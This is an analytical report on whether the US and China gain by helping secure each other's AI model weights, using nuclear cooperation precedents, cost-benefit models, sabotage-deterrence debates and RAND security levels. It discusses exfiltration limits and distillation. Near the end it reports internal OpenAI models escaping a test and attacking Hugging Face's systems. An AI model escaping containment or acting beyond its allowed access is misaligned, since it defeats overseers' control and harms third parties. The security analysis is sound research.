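The espionage was real, but the evidence linking it to the exchange was weak. The informant appeared in 1995 and the workshops began in 1996, so the informant's evidence can't have come from them. Earlier visits, dating back to 1978, are harder to rule out as a source. The FBI's main suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, though Hecker considers his security breaches egregious.

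Hecker also argues that China cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories recruited people, ran experiments and checked computer models against the results. China's weapons academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines. This argument may worry American officials more than it reassures them, because what China learned was useful to its weapons program, even though none of it was stolen. Scientists who work together closely enough to pass on tacit knowledge about security will also pass on some knowledge of how their laboratories work. The same would probably apply to AI. A Chinese engineer who spent six months at an American company learning how it protects model weights would also see a good deal of how it trains models.

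After the Cox Report, American agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and China broke off relations with the American weapons laboratories. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, wrote to propose resuming the exchange, but the attempt failed over the letter's wording. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted the letter to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". Qian would not give way, partly because the espionage charges had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists, whose families now thought they had copied American work. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed restarting the exchange with less sensitive activities "identified as mutually beneficial", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security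 Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

A signed letter might not have produced much security work anyway. Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The academy was much more interested in basic science. A recipient that isn't desperate for help can ask for something else in return, and in this case the academy wanted research with obvious value for weapons.

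### The warhead exchange and the information barrier

American and Russian weapons scientists went further and worked together on more sensitive technology. Their governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement in 1994, extended it in 2000 and let it expire in 2005. Pregenzer (2011), in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*, describes a project in which a Russian institute developed an automatic system for monitoring and counting warheads in storage and in transit. The institute used only Russian technology and built a facility to simulate both conditions. Experts from Sandia helped evaluate the design and the test results. The work continued after the agreement expired but stopped in December 2008, just before a planned test of the whole system.

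The Russians used their own components, so they did not have to trust American equipment near their warheads. A rival's security product may contain a hidden weakness, which is easy to conceal in software. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency had deliberately put a flaw in an international standard for generating the random numbers used in encryption. Chinese and American AI companies would likewise have good reason to prefer each other's advice to each other's security software.

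American participants said in interviews that, without describing their own work, they could often tell Russian colleagues that an approach would fail. This supports Ding's view that familiarity makes complex transfers possible. Hecker suggests that work with Russia was also easier than work with China because Americans and Russians met as peers, while China had more to learn from any contact. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. If equality mattered more than trust, two AI developers of similar ability could work together with less to lose than a leader and a distant follower.

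The exchange also dealt with how to verify disarmament without revealing secrets. An inspector can check whether a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon by measuring its radiation. But a full measurement also reveals the plutonium's mass, age and mix of isotopes, some of which Russian law kept secret. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and reveals only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. Scientists demonstrated one at Los Alamos in 2000.

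Before any measurement, the two sides agree on a question, for example whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material. The host puts the closed container in front of a detector, and a computer behind the barrier calculates the ratio. The display shows yes if the ratio is below 0.1 and no otherwise, so containers with ratios of 0.05 and 0.09 produce the same answer. Shielding keeps stray electronic signals from escaping, the device stores its results only briefly, and a separate circuit shuts everything down if it detects tampering.

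The question has to stay fixed. An inspector who could change the limit might ask about 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075, halving the range each time. Ten questions after the first would narrow the secret ratio to a range about 0.0001 wide. The host also needs to know that the device contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspector needs to know that nobody has rigged the display to show yes for everything. Both have to examine or test the equipment, and neither can be left alone with it afterwards.

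Participants considered the system workable, but no government has used it to verify a treaty. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them, and did not require proof of what was inside a stored container. A treaty on dismantling warheads might have required it, but the two governments never concluded one. Designers of checks on AI chips have since borrowed the idea. The Los Alamos demonstration succeeded, but the scientists involved wanted it to work, so it gives these designers much weaker evidence than years of use against a host with a reason to cheat would.

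### Cooperation with a richer China

Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes resumed in the 2000s and grew as the country became richer. Hecker's Chinese colleagues did not at first regard nuclear terrorism as a Chinese problem, whereas the Russian record takes a shared fear of theft for granted throughout. It took several visits and workshops, with the 2008 Beijing Olympics approaching, for the Americans to persuade them. American laboratories and Chinese agencies then improved security at sites with radioactive sources near Olympic venues (eight sites by Hecker's count, seven by Pregenzer's). This was the closest American work in China came to the Nunn-Lugar model, with experts from both countries strengthening real sites against a third party. The material could have gone into a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactivity with ordinary explosives, but not into a nuclear weapon.

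In January 2011 the American and Chinese governments agreed to build a nuclear security center near Beijing, with training facilities and laboratories for testing equipment. Pregenzer calls it a substantial investment by both countries and notes that the designers based the test facilities largely on Sandia's. The center opened in March 2016. Hecker believes that this and earlier cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, including military ones, because civilian experts passed on what they had learned. But he concedes that Americans are not sure how much the military sites adopted, because they lost direct contact with those sites. The improvement at civilian sites is much better established.

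Stanford University ran a less official program from 2014 to 2020. Brandt and Hecker (2023) explain in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* that its organisers assumed China could by then build any security system it considered essential, so they focused on what such systems should protect against rather than on equipment. American and Chinese specialists first studied how to detect smuggled nuclear material and trace its origin. They then held exercises in which mixed groups talked through an imagined radiological attack, and later turned to North Korea's nuclear program. Discussing threats and requirements allowed them to largely avoid both military secrets and American worries about losing intellectual property. The Covid-19 pandemic halted the work in early 2020.

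Government engagement on nuclear security has since broken down because of strategic competition, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial dialogue at the center near Beijing, part of a series that began in 2018. Experts discussed new reactor designs, attacks on civilian nuclear sites, and the use of AI to help guard nuclear material by detecting intruders and managing data. The published account does not mention guarding AI itself. Such meetings keep experts acquainted, which seems to have some value given Ding's argument, but the participants cannot grant access to sites or commit government money.

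### Comparing the cases

China's case, unlike Russia's, shows that a recipient does not have to be poor or in crisis to cooperate on security. China did more with the United States in 2008 and 2011 than in 1994, when it was poorer. Greater wealth changed the cooperation from demonstrations of American equipment to a jointly funded center and joint analysis of threats. But the Americans were never able to install or check protection at a Chinese weapons site. The closest AI equivalent would be two rivals training each other's security staff and discussing common threats while keeping each other away from their most valuable model weights.

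These few cases cannot prove that complexity, trust or anything else decides the outcome. Scholars chose cases in which governments cooperated or openly considered it, which leaves out rivals who never raised the subject and any who cooperated in secret. The possible causes are also hard to separate. Russia had closer ties to American scientists than China did, was poorer, and was nearer to the American level in weapons knowledge. Any of these differences could explain why the work went further in Russia. Most of the accounts come from Americans who ran the programs and wanted them to continue. It is also unknown whether, without the Cox Report in 1999, the exchange with China would have reached its weapons sites or ended over some other dispute.

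| Case | Recipient's wealth | Complexity of the technology | Prior contact between experts | Outcome | Cause of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early permissive action links, United States to Soviet Union, 1960s | A superpower that could pay for its own | Low | Little | Americans passed on the idea | None: it needed no continuing program |
| Chinese requests for permissive action links, 1982 and early 1990s | Limited, but the state was stable | Low for old locks, high for current ones | Occasional visits | The United States refused | Never began |
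| US-China laboratory exchange, 1994–1999 | Limited, but China paid its own share | Moderate, and separate from weapons | Visits since 1978, little joint security work with weapons scientists | Workshops and one demonstration | Cox Report, after which China broke off contact |
| US-Russian warhead exchange, 1994–2005 | In severe financial trouble | High | Laboratory contacts since 1992 and a joint test-monitoring experiment in 1988 | A monitoring system and an information barrier, neither used under a treaty | The agreement expired amid diplomatic difficulties and rising costs |
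| US-China civilian work and the center near Beijing, 2004 onward | Growing fast | Moderate | Safeguards training since 1984 | Upgrades before the Olympics, and a center opened in 2016 | Strategic competition ended official engagement |
| Stanford's projects with Chinese experts, 2014–2020 | Able to build any system it needed | Low: analysis and exercises | Decades of acquaintance | Shared analysis of threats | Pandemic |

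## Models of when a state gains by helping a rival secure its assets

A formal model can show what each government would have to believe for cooperation on security to make sense, though it can't answer the questions the nuclear cases leave open.

### The donor's sum and the recipient's

A donor gains from securing a rival's assets if

(p0 − p1) × L > c + g

Here p0 and p1 are the yearly chances, before and after the aid, that a third party steals the assets. L is the donor's loss from a theft, c is the yearly cost of the aid, and g is the value of the advantage the rival gets from the aid each year. This test is an illustration that doesn't come from any published model, and the numbers below are invented.

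Suppose the aid cuts the chance of theft from 10 per cent a year to 4 per cent, and a theft would cost the donor $50 billion. The aid then saves the donor an expected $3 billion a year. If it costs $0.5 billion and the rival's advantage is worth $1 billion, the donor gains $1.5 billion overall. If the advantage is worth $3 billion, the donor loses $0.5 billion. The aid reduces the risk of theft equally in both cases, so a government can accept that aid would prevent thefts and still be right to refuse to provide it.

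The hardest number to estimate is g. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes how joint safety work could make a rival's AI more capable, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give a hostile participant a chance to do harm. Security aid carries similar risks, since an engineer who explains how an American company isolates the machines that hold its weights also tells Chinese hackers what defenses they would have to get past.

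The recipient should accept help if s + m > k, where s is the value it places on better security, m is the money it receives, and k is the harm to it from what it reveals.

Suppose s is $0.3 billion, k is $1 billion, and $0.4 billion of the donor's $0.5 billion reaches the recipient. A government that can easily raise money values the $0.4 billion at face value. Adding s gives $0.7 billion, which is less than k, so it refuses. A government that can neither pay its guards nor borrow might value each dollar at three times its face value. The same aid is then worth $1.2 billion to it, and adding s gives $1.5 billion, which is more than k, so it accepts. Russia in 1992 resembled the second government, whereas the United States and China today can both raise money easily.

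### What money can buy from a rich state

The donor could offer more. Another $0.4 billion would persuade the solvent government and still leave the donor in the first example $1.1 billion ahead. But a larger payment may also raise k, because accepting aid hurts a government's pride. Von Twickel (2012) reported in the *Moscow Times* that by October 2012 Russian officials disliked the Nunn-Lugar program because it reduced their country to an aid recipient. Russia had received about $5 billion by then, according to its Foreign Ministry, and more money would have done little to address the complaint.

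A rich state can afford to secure its own dangerous assets. If it hasn't, it may not know how, in which case training would help more than money, or it may think the risk too small to justify the expense. In the second case, a subsidy could change its decision, and a donor may have reason to offer one if a theft would hurt the donor more than the recipient. Suppose a security system costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by six percentage points. If a theft would cost the recipient $10 billion, the system saves it an expected $0.6 billion a year, so it won't buy the system. If the same theft would cost the donor $50 billion, the system saves the donor an expected $3 billion a year, so the donor has good reason to cover the $0.4 billion shortfall.

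A state can have reason to pay for a rich rival's security, but only if a theft would hurt it more than the rival. Terrorists whose quarrel was only with Washington, for example, might steal Chinese weights and use them against American targets. A pathogen designed with stolen weights, by contrast, would threaten both countries. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the United States and China may share an interest in containing AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons, as Washington and Moscow came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He warns that this kind of work is much harder to monitor and has far more civilian uses. If Fearon is right about the shared interest, each government already has a strong reason to pay for its own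 security.

This is the most serious weakness in the Nunn-Lugar precedent, because Russia in the 1990s could not afford the protection that American money bought. A donor dealing with a rich rival still has two options that would each do more than cash. It can raise s by offering expertise that the rival lacks, and it can lower k by letting the rival install its own equipment and prove the result with photographs.

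### Would the recipient have paid anyway?

Strictly, p0 should be the chance of theft without the aid, which may be lower than the chance before the aid began. Additionality is the difference a donor's money makes to the outcome. If a rich recipient would have cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent on its own, aid that brings it down to 4 per cent has removed only one percentage point. That reduction is worth $0.5 billion a year, so the donor in the first example now loses $1 billion.

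During George W. Bush's first term, Dvorkin (2015) recalls, Republicans wanted to curtail the Cooperative Threat Reduction program because Russia was spending heavily on modernising its nuclear arsenal and could afford to scrap its old weapons itself. Congress cut the funding in 2002, then restored it after a review known as the Baker-Cutler report. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* had taken a middle position in the late 1990s, arguing that Russia should bear most of the cost of the cuts required by the START I treaty and that American aid should encourage it to meet the timetable. On that view, the aid mainly sped up the cuts. This is valuable when the danger recurs every year, because securing a weapons store two years early avoids two years of risk.

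Aid that replaces a recipient's own spending frees that money for other uses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the program had eased the Russian military's budget problems and freed resources for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons. This objection holds only to the extent that Russia would otherwise have paid for the work itself. American money for alarms at a plutonium store freed no Russian money if Moscow would have left the store unguarded, but paying to scrap a missile freed the full cost of the job if a treaty would have led Moscow to scrap it anyway. The objection is therefore stronger against the missile work than against the work on nuclear material.

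An AI company might spend the savings on training larger models. Supplying equipment instead of cash would not prevent this, because a company that had planned to buy the equipment would still have the money. Aid that replaces a company's own spending is therefore worse for the donor, because it reduces the risk by less and raises g.

### Sharing technology instead of paying

A leading state can offer knowledge instead of money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stays out of the race in return.

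The players are two states with different stocks of basic AI knowledge. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which has a fixed cost. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. Once both have seen the results, the leading state decides how much knowledge to hand over. The two states split the benefit of knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps the whole benefit of anything it alone knows. At some point that neither can predict, a discovery turns out to be "transformative AI" and the race ends. The winner receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

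Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, both resume racing and never return to the bargain.

This arrangement needs no outside enforcement. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first and no longer suffers from the laggard's failures. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research. It also stays close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

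Paying a rival not to race can fail in cases where sharing knowledge with it would work. A leader that pays keeps pulling ahead, until the rival is too far behind to race and the leader can stop paying. The rival can foresee this, so it would start racing shortly before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying sooner. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, and the two never make the deal. Stafford and Trager find that this happens when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. Cash works under other conditions, including some where sharing knowledge does not.

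Stafford and Trager's best-known result concerns the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard. In one worked example, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the transformative one. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it would probably win anyway. Both keep the bargain only when the gap is exactly two. A high penalty for losing helps sustain the bargain. When Stafford and Trager reduce that penalty from 4 to 1, the leader has too little to fear from a race, and the bargain fails at every gap.

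The gap has to be in a middle range only if ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. If they are worth less, a large gap can prevent a race by itself, and if they are worth too much, no gap will prevent one. The United States and China may well be in that last situation, judging by the money now going into AI in both countries.

Stafford and Trager also model states that cannot watch each other perfectly. In one variant, the laggard can do research in secret. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it agrees to share one at fixed intervals instead. In both variants, the bargain still holds for some parameter values but not all.

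The historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, and from 1967 the drafters added promises of civilian nuclear technology. The scholar Dane Swango disputes that this was a bargain, because the United States had not committed to helping countries that gave up the bomb and did help some that stayed outside the treaty. The results are also disputed. Some studies find that countries given civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons program less likely.

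### Does the bargain fit security aid?

Stafford and Trager's model is about sharing capability, and much of its reasoning does not apply when the leader shares security instead. Better security does not keep a laggard close behind the leader, so it does not preserve the laggard's threat to resume racing. The laggard in the model also gives up research altogether, whereas under a Nunn-Lugar program for AI, China would only have to guard what it has. Finally, the model does not include theft. The nearest equivalent is the failures caused by the laggard's research, which end when the research does, but stored weights can be stolen whether or not anyone is still doing research.

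The punishment does not carry over either. A leader can punish a rival that breaks the deal by no longer sharing discoveries, but a donor that stops guarding a rival's weights exposes itself to the theft it was trying to prevent. Congress faced this problem when some members wanted to make Nunn-Lugar aid depend on Russia's military and foreign policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents replied that Russia would give up the aid, keep its weapons and leave its policies unchanged. The House debated such conditions for the 1997 budget, but the final law left them out. A donor has less need of a threat if it benefits from each improvement as soon as the recipient makes it. It can pay for one site at a time and stop whenever the next one isn't worth the money.

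There is also no clear reason to expect the gap to matter in the same way. If the rival is far behind, a thief would get little from its weights, so L is small. If the rival is nearly level with the donor, L is large, but g could be larger or smaller, because the rival has less to learn from the donor but even a small leak could be enough to put it ahead.

Security aid might also change how the recipient behaves. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states race to deploy a dangerous technology, choosing between a safer version and a more powerful one. Making the technology safer lowers the risk of each version, but it can also lead a state to deploy a more powerful version, and sometimes the total risk rises. By analogy, a government that believed its weights were safe from theft might let its companies build models it would otherwise have thought too dangerous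 to keep. In the first example, the donor no longer gains from the aid if it leads the recipient to build models whose theft would cost the donor more than $87.5 billion, instead of $50 billion.

Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the total risk when the rivals are bitter enemies. Such rivals are already more willing to take risks, so added safety does less to tempt them into taking more. If the analogy holds, hostility between Washington and Beijing is a reason to worry less that safety improvements will encourage risk-taking.

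### Security against deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would count better protection of a rival's AI as a harm in itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff, mutual assured AI malfunction, that lasts only while each power can detect and sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost everything). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, cites lax security at most AI companies as one reason the threat of sabotage is realistic. It advises states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

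This advice is hard to reconcile with the proposal's other aim, keeping weights from terrorists, because spies and thieves can often get in the same way.

Hendrycks and Khoja would resolve this by gradually supplementing espionage with agreed verification, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. Inspectors come by appointment, so the owner can admit them and keep everyone else out. Security aid that brought foreign specialists to a site could serve the same purpose. No such inspections exist yet, so each side still has to rely on spying.

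How much a rival would lose from better protection of a state's AI assets depends on how it would need to attack them. Large data centers give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily hide them underground, and securing model weights does not protect the building from a missile. Better computer security would mainly stop hackers from stealing weights or quietly tampering with a training run. That could make a crisis more dangerous by removing a rival's mildest forms of sabotage and leaving the violent ones.

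Watching a rival's AI work from outside may not be enough, either. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that chips and data centers are a poor guide to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that owed much to better algorithms and needed far less hardware than competing American models. To follow work on algorithms, a rival needs sources inside the company, and Arnold warns that such sources can also steal what they see. Access that lets Beijing judge how close an American company is to superintelligence would probably also help Beijing catch up.

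Aiming for defences that stop criminals but not the intelligence service of a major power would be a poor basis for policy, though many companies may be in roughly that position now without intending it. A company can't leave a flaw open for one government and be sure nobody else will find it, and as hacking tools improve, criminal groups will be able to do what once took a major state.

Critics of the proposal doubt that the vulnerability is worth preserving. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that nobody knows which advance should trigger an attack, that states may be able to conceal their projects, and that they can rebuild what an attacker destroys. An attacker would also risk war. The alternative they describe, which they admit is risky, is to harden AI projects, hide their progress and threaten massive retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025)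 is more favorable to deterrence because deterrence would slow both sides, but it warns that better surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. Deterrence by sabotage could then weaken even if neither side helped the other with security.

The prospect of stealing AI models may also help keep the peace. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that China might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, steal the results and then put them to better use. A government with that plan has little reason to attack American data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, securing model weights would reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk of attack.

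Secrecy is a problem even if nobody threatens sabotage. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when that risk is low, self-interest can lead both to hold back when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its competitor responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Good security makes it easier to hide capabilities, so rivals that help each other with security would benefit from also agreeing on what each will disclose.

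A supporter of deterrence by sabotage would count the leverage that a donor gives up as part of g. In the first example, the aid is no longer worthwhile for the donor once g exceeds $2.5 billion a year, and anyone who thinks that only the threat of sabotage prevents a bid for world domination would put g far higher than that. If Wildeford and Delaney's doubts are right, the lost leverage would add almost nothing to g.

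## Security studies of model weights, which can be copied

The fences, seals and inventories that Americans introduced in the former Soviet Union suited uranium because a thief has to carry it away. Stealing 30 of the 600 kilograms in Kazakhstan would have left a shortfall in the inventory. The thief would have had enough for about one bomb and could not have copied the uranium to make more.

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. The thief can also make a thousand more copies for almost nothing and keep them in several countries, so nobody could be confident of recovering them all. Using a stolen copy costs far less than training a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the best models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word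 fragments that a model reads and writes.

### Slowing down the file

Thirty kilograms of uranium fits in the boot of a car, but a large file takes time to send out of a building. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, about nine days at 10 megabits a second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

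A company that limits outgoing data therefore gives its staff days or weeks to notice a theft. Many other defences fail completely once an intruder has a valid password, but with this limit the intruder still needs nine days to copy the weights. It works best if engineers build it into hardware that nobody can reprogram remotely.

A limit on outgoing data must still allow for the text that customers receive. If 100 million people each receive a thousand words a day from a model, the company sends out about 0.6 terabytes of text daily. A limit high enough to allow that would let the one-terabyte file leave in about 40 hours. Researchers inside the company need far less outgoing data, so a strict limit is easier to impose on a model that the company has not yet released. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible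 with normal business, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate use.

The company could divide its customers among ten data centers and give each center a tenth of the limit. The file would then need about 17 days to leave any one center, but ten sites would hold a copy instead of one. If each site has a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. Sites that run the same software share some flaws, so their risks would tend to be correlated, and the true figure would lie between 2 and 18 per cent.

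Ten stores of uranium would run the same 18 per cent risk, but a thief who broke into one would get only a tenth of the stock, whereas a thief who breaks into one of ten data centers gets the whole model. Securing only some of the sites is therefore worth less for model weights than for uranium. When the Energy Department had secured 14 per cent of Russia's weapons-usable material, that material was safer whatever happened to the rest. If a donor cut the yearly risk from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent at nine of the ten data centers, the overall risk would still be 2.9 per cent, and most of it would come from the one site the donor had not reached.

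In the two best-known leaks of model weights, the weights apparently got out through someone to whom the company had given access. Meta's weights appeared online in 2023, and the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND counts one of these as a certain case of a leading model's weights being permanently leaked and the other as an arguable case. A program to protect weights would have to cover every cloud provider, customer and research partner with a copy, or persuade companies to give copies to fewer of them.

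### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security now uses the scale from RAND's 2024 study. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. They then listed 38 ways to steal weights, looked for real cases of each, and asked the experts how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. Each level on the scale is the protection needed against one of those classes, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

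| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Two-step sign-in, access logs, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of all copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, a program against insiders, two independent layers of defence |
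| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| 5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network cut off from the outside world, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

RAND advises companies to consolidate copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access to them. It also advises them to hire skilled outsiders to attempt a break-in and to adopt confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this limit unnecessary or unworkable.

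The levels rest on expert judgment, because most theft by the best state hackers never becomes public. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and disagreed more at each step up. At the top of the scale, some believed the measures for level 3 would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The scale is therefore a better guide to keeping out criminals than to keeping out the Chinese or American intelligence services. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

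### Security at AI companies since 2024

Companies publish little about how well they protect their weights, partly because a full account would help a thief. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the data leaving the systems that hold its weights, but it aimed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, not the most capable governments. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites an investigation in which the consultancy Gladstone AI compared the laboratories' security to Swiss cheese. Gladstone also thought that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to model weights. Gladstone had unusual access to industry insiders, but its claim about China is a judgment, and no government theft of a leading company's weights seems to have been publicly confirmed.

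That absence is weak evidence of safety. Copying weights removes nothing from an inventory, so a theft can go undetected, and a victim that does detect one may prefer to keep quiet. Less valuable material does leak. Lohn mentions a leak of Anthropic's program code in spring 2026, from which outsiders learned how the company tried to sabotage models trained to imitate its own.

*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts an accident in July 2026 that showed a different weakness. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, reported an automated attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out after escaping an internal test. Nobody stole weights from OpenAI, but a company that can't reliably contain a model during a test has reason to doubt that it can keep the model's weights secure.

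Engineers have made more progress on designing level 5 facilities than on building them. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has worked with security staff from several AI companies on what level 5 would require. It aims to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for a company to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of a standard. It is meant to protect against an opponent with the equivalent of a thousand experts, up to $1 billion and several years to spend on one operation.

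In this design, the weights stay in an enclave, a small network that runs only approved software and sits inside a single building. The enclave is part of a larger network that researchers use, and neither connects to the internet. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the enclave, and the company sets the cap based on the model's size. To stay under it, the company can process results inside the enclave and send out only the conclusions. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. Anything too big for the cap leaves on encrypted drives under guard, so training one model across several distant sites may be impossible.

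The draft also lists protections that companies can't yet buy or provide themselves. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to keep intruders out of their memory, and chipmakers don't design commercial chips to resist attackers with physical access. Private background checks may not be enough against a foreign intelligence service, so governments might have to help vet staff.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task. It argues that a company could now use proven technology to build a level 5 site for running a finished model, rather than training one. Such a site would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors. The report therefore recommends it for national security and emergency work, which leaves out the consumer services that earn AI companies much of their money. The report proposes only an architecture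 so far, and urges others to begin detailed design and prototyping.

### Copying the ability without the file

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can give a rival part of a model's ability even if the model's weights never leave the enclave. Developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across many accounts and platforms.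 China's embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

A limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to prevent distillation. Ten billion tokens are about 45 gigabytes of text, less than 5 per cent of the one-terabyte file in the example, and the company deliberately sends that text to people who appear to be customers. The available defences are to check who the customers are, cap each account's usage, and look for patterns of use that suggest someone is collecting training data. Each of these adds some inconvenience for customers, and Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that companies have to weigh preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

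It is uncertain how much of a model's ability distillation transfers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A model can seem to match another on standard tests and still be weaker at other work. Lohn doubts that American statutes on hacking, copyright or economic espionage clearly forbid distillation.

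Distillation makes it harder to win support in Washington for a program of mutual security help. American officials believe that the Chinese companies whose weights they would be helping to protect got some of their models' ability from American models. Better security at those companies would not address that complaint, and an American company would gain more from stricter checks on its own customers.

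### How much time protection buys

Criminals who want a capable model can also wait for a company to publish one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated the delay on 3 December 2026. It took the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

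Other estimates of general ability are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete.

The delay is longer for hacking, which matters more here because it is one of the hazardous capabilities that make weights worth guarding. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two leading Chinese open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, used a different index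 and found a similar lag for a newer Chinese model. These tests leave out much of what real attackers face, including defenders who respond, but that probably affects each model's score more than it affects the comparison between models.

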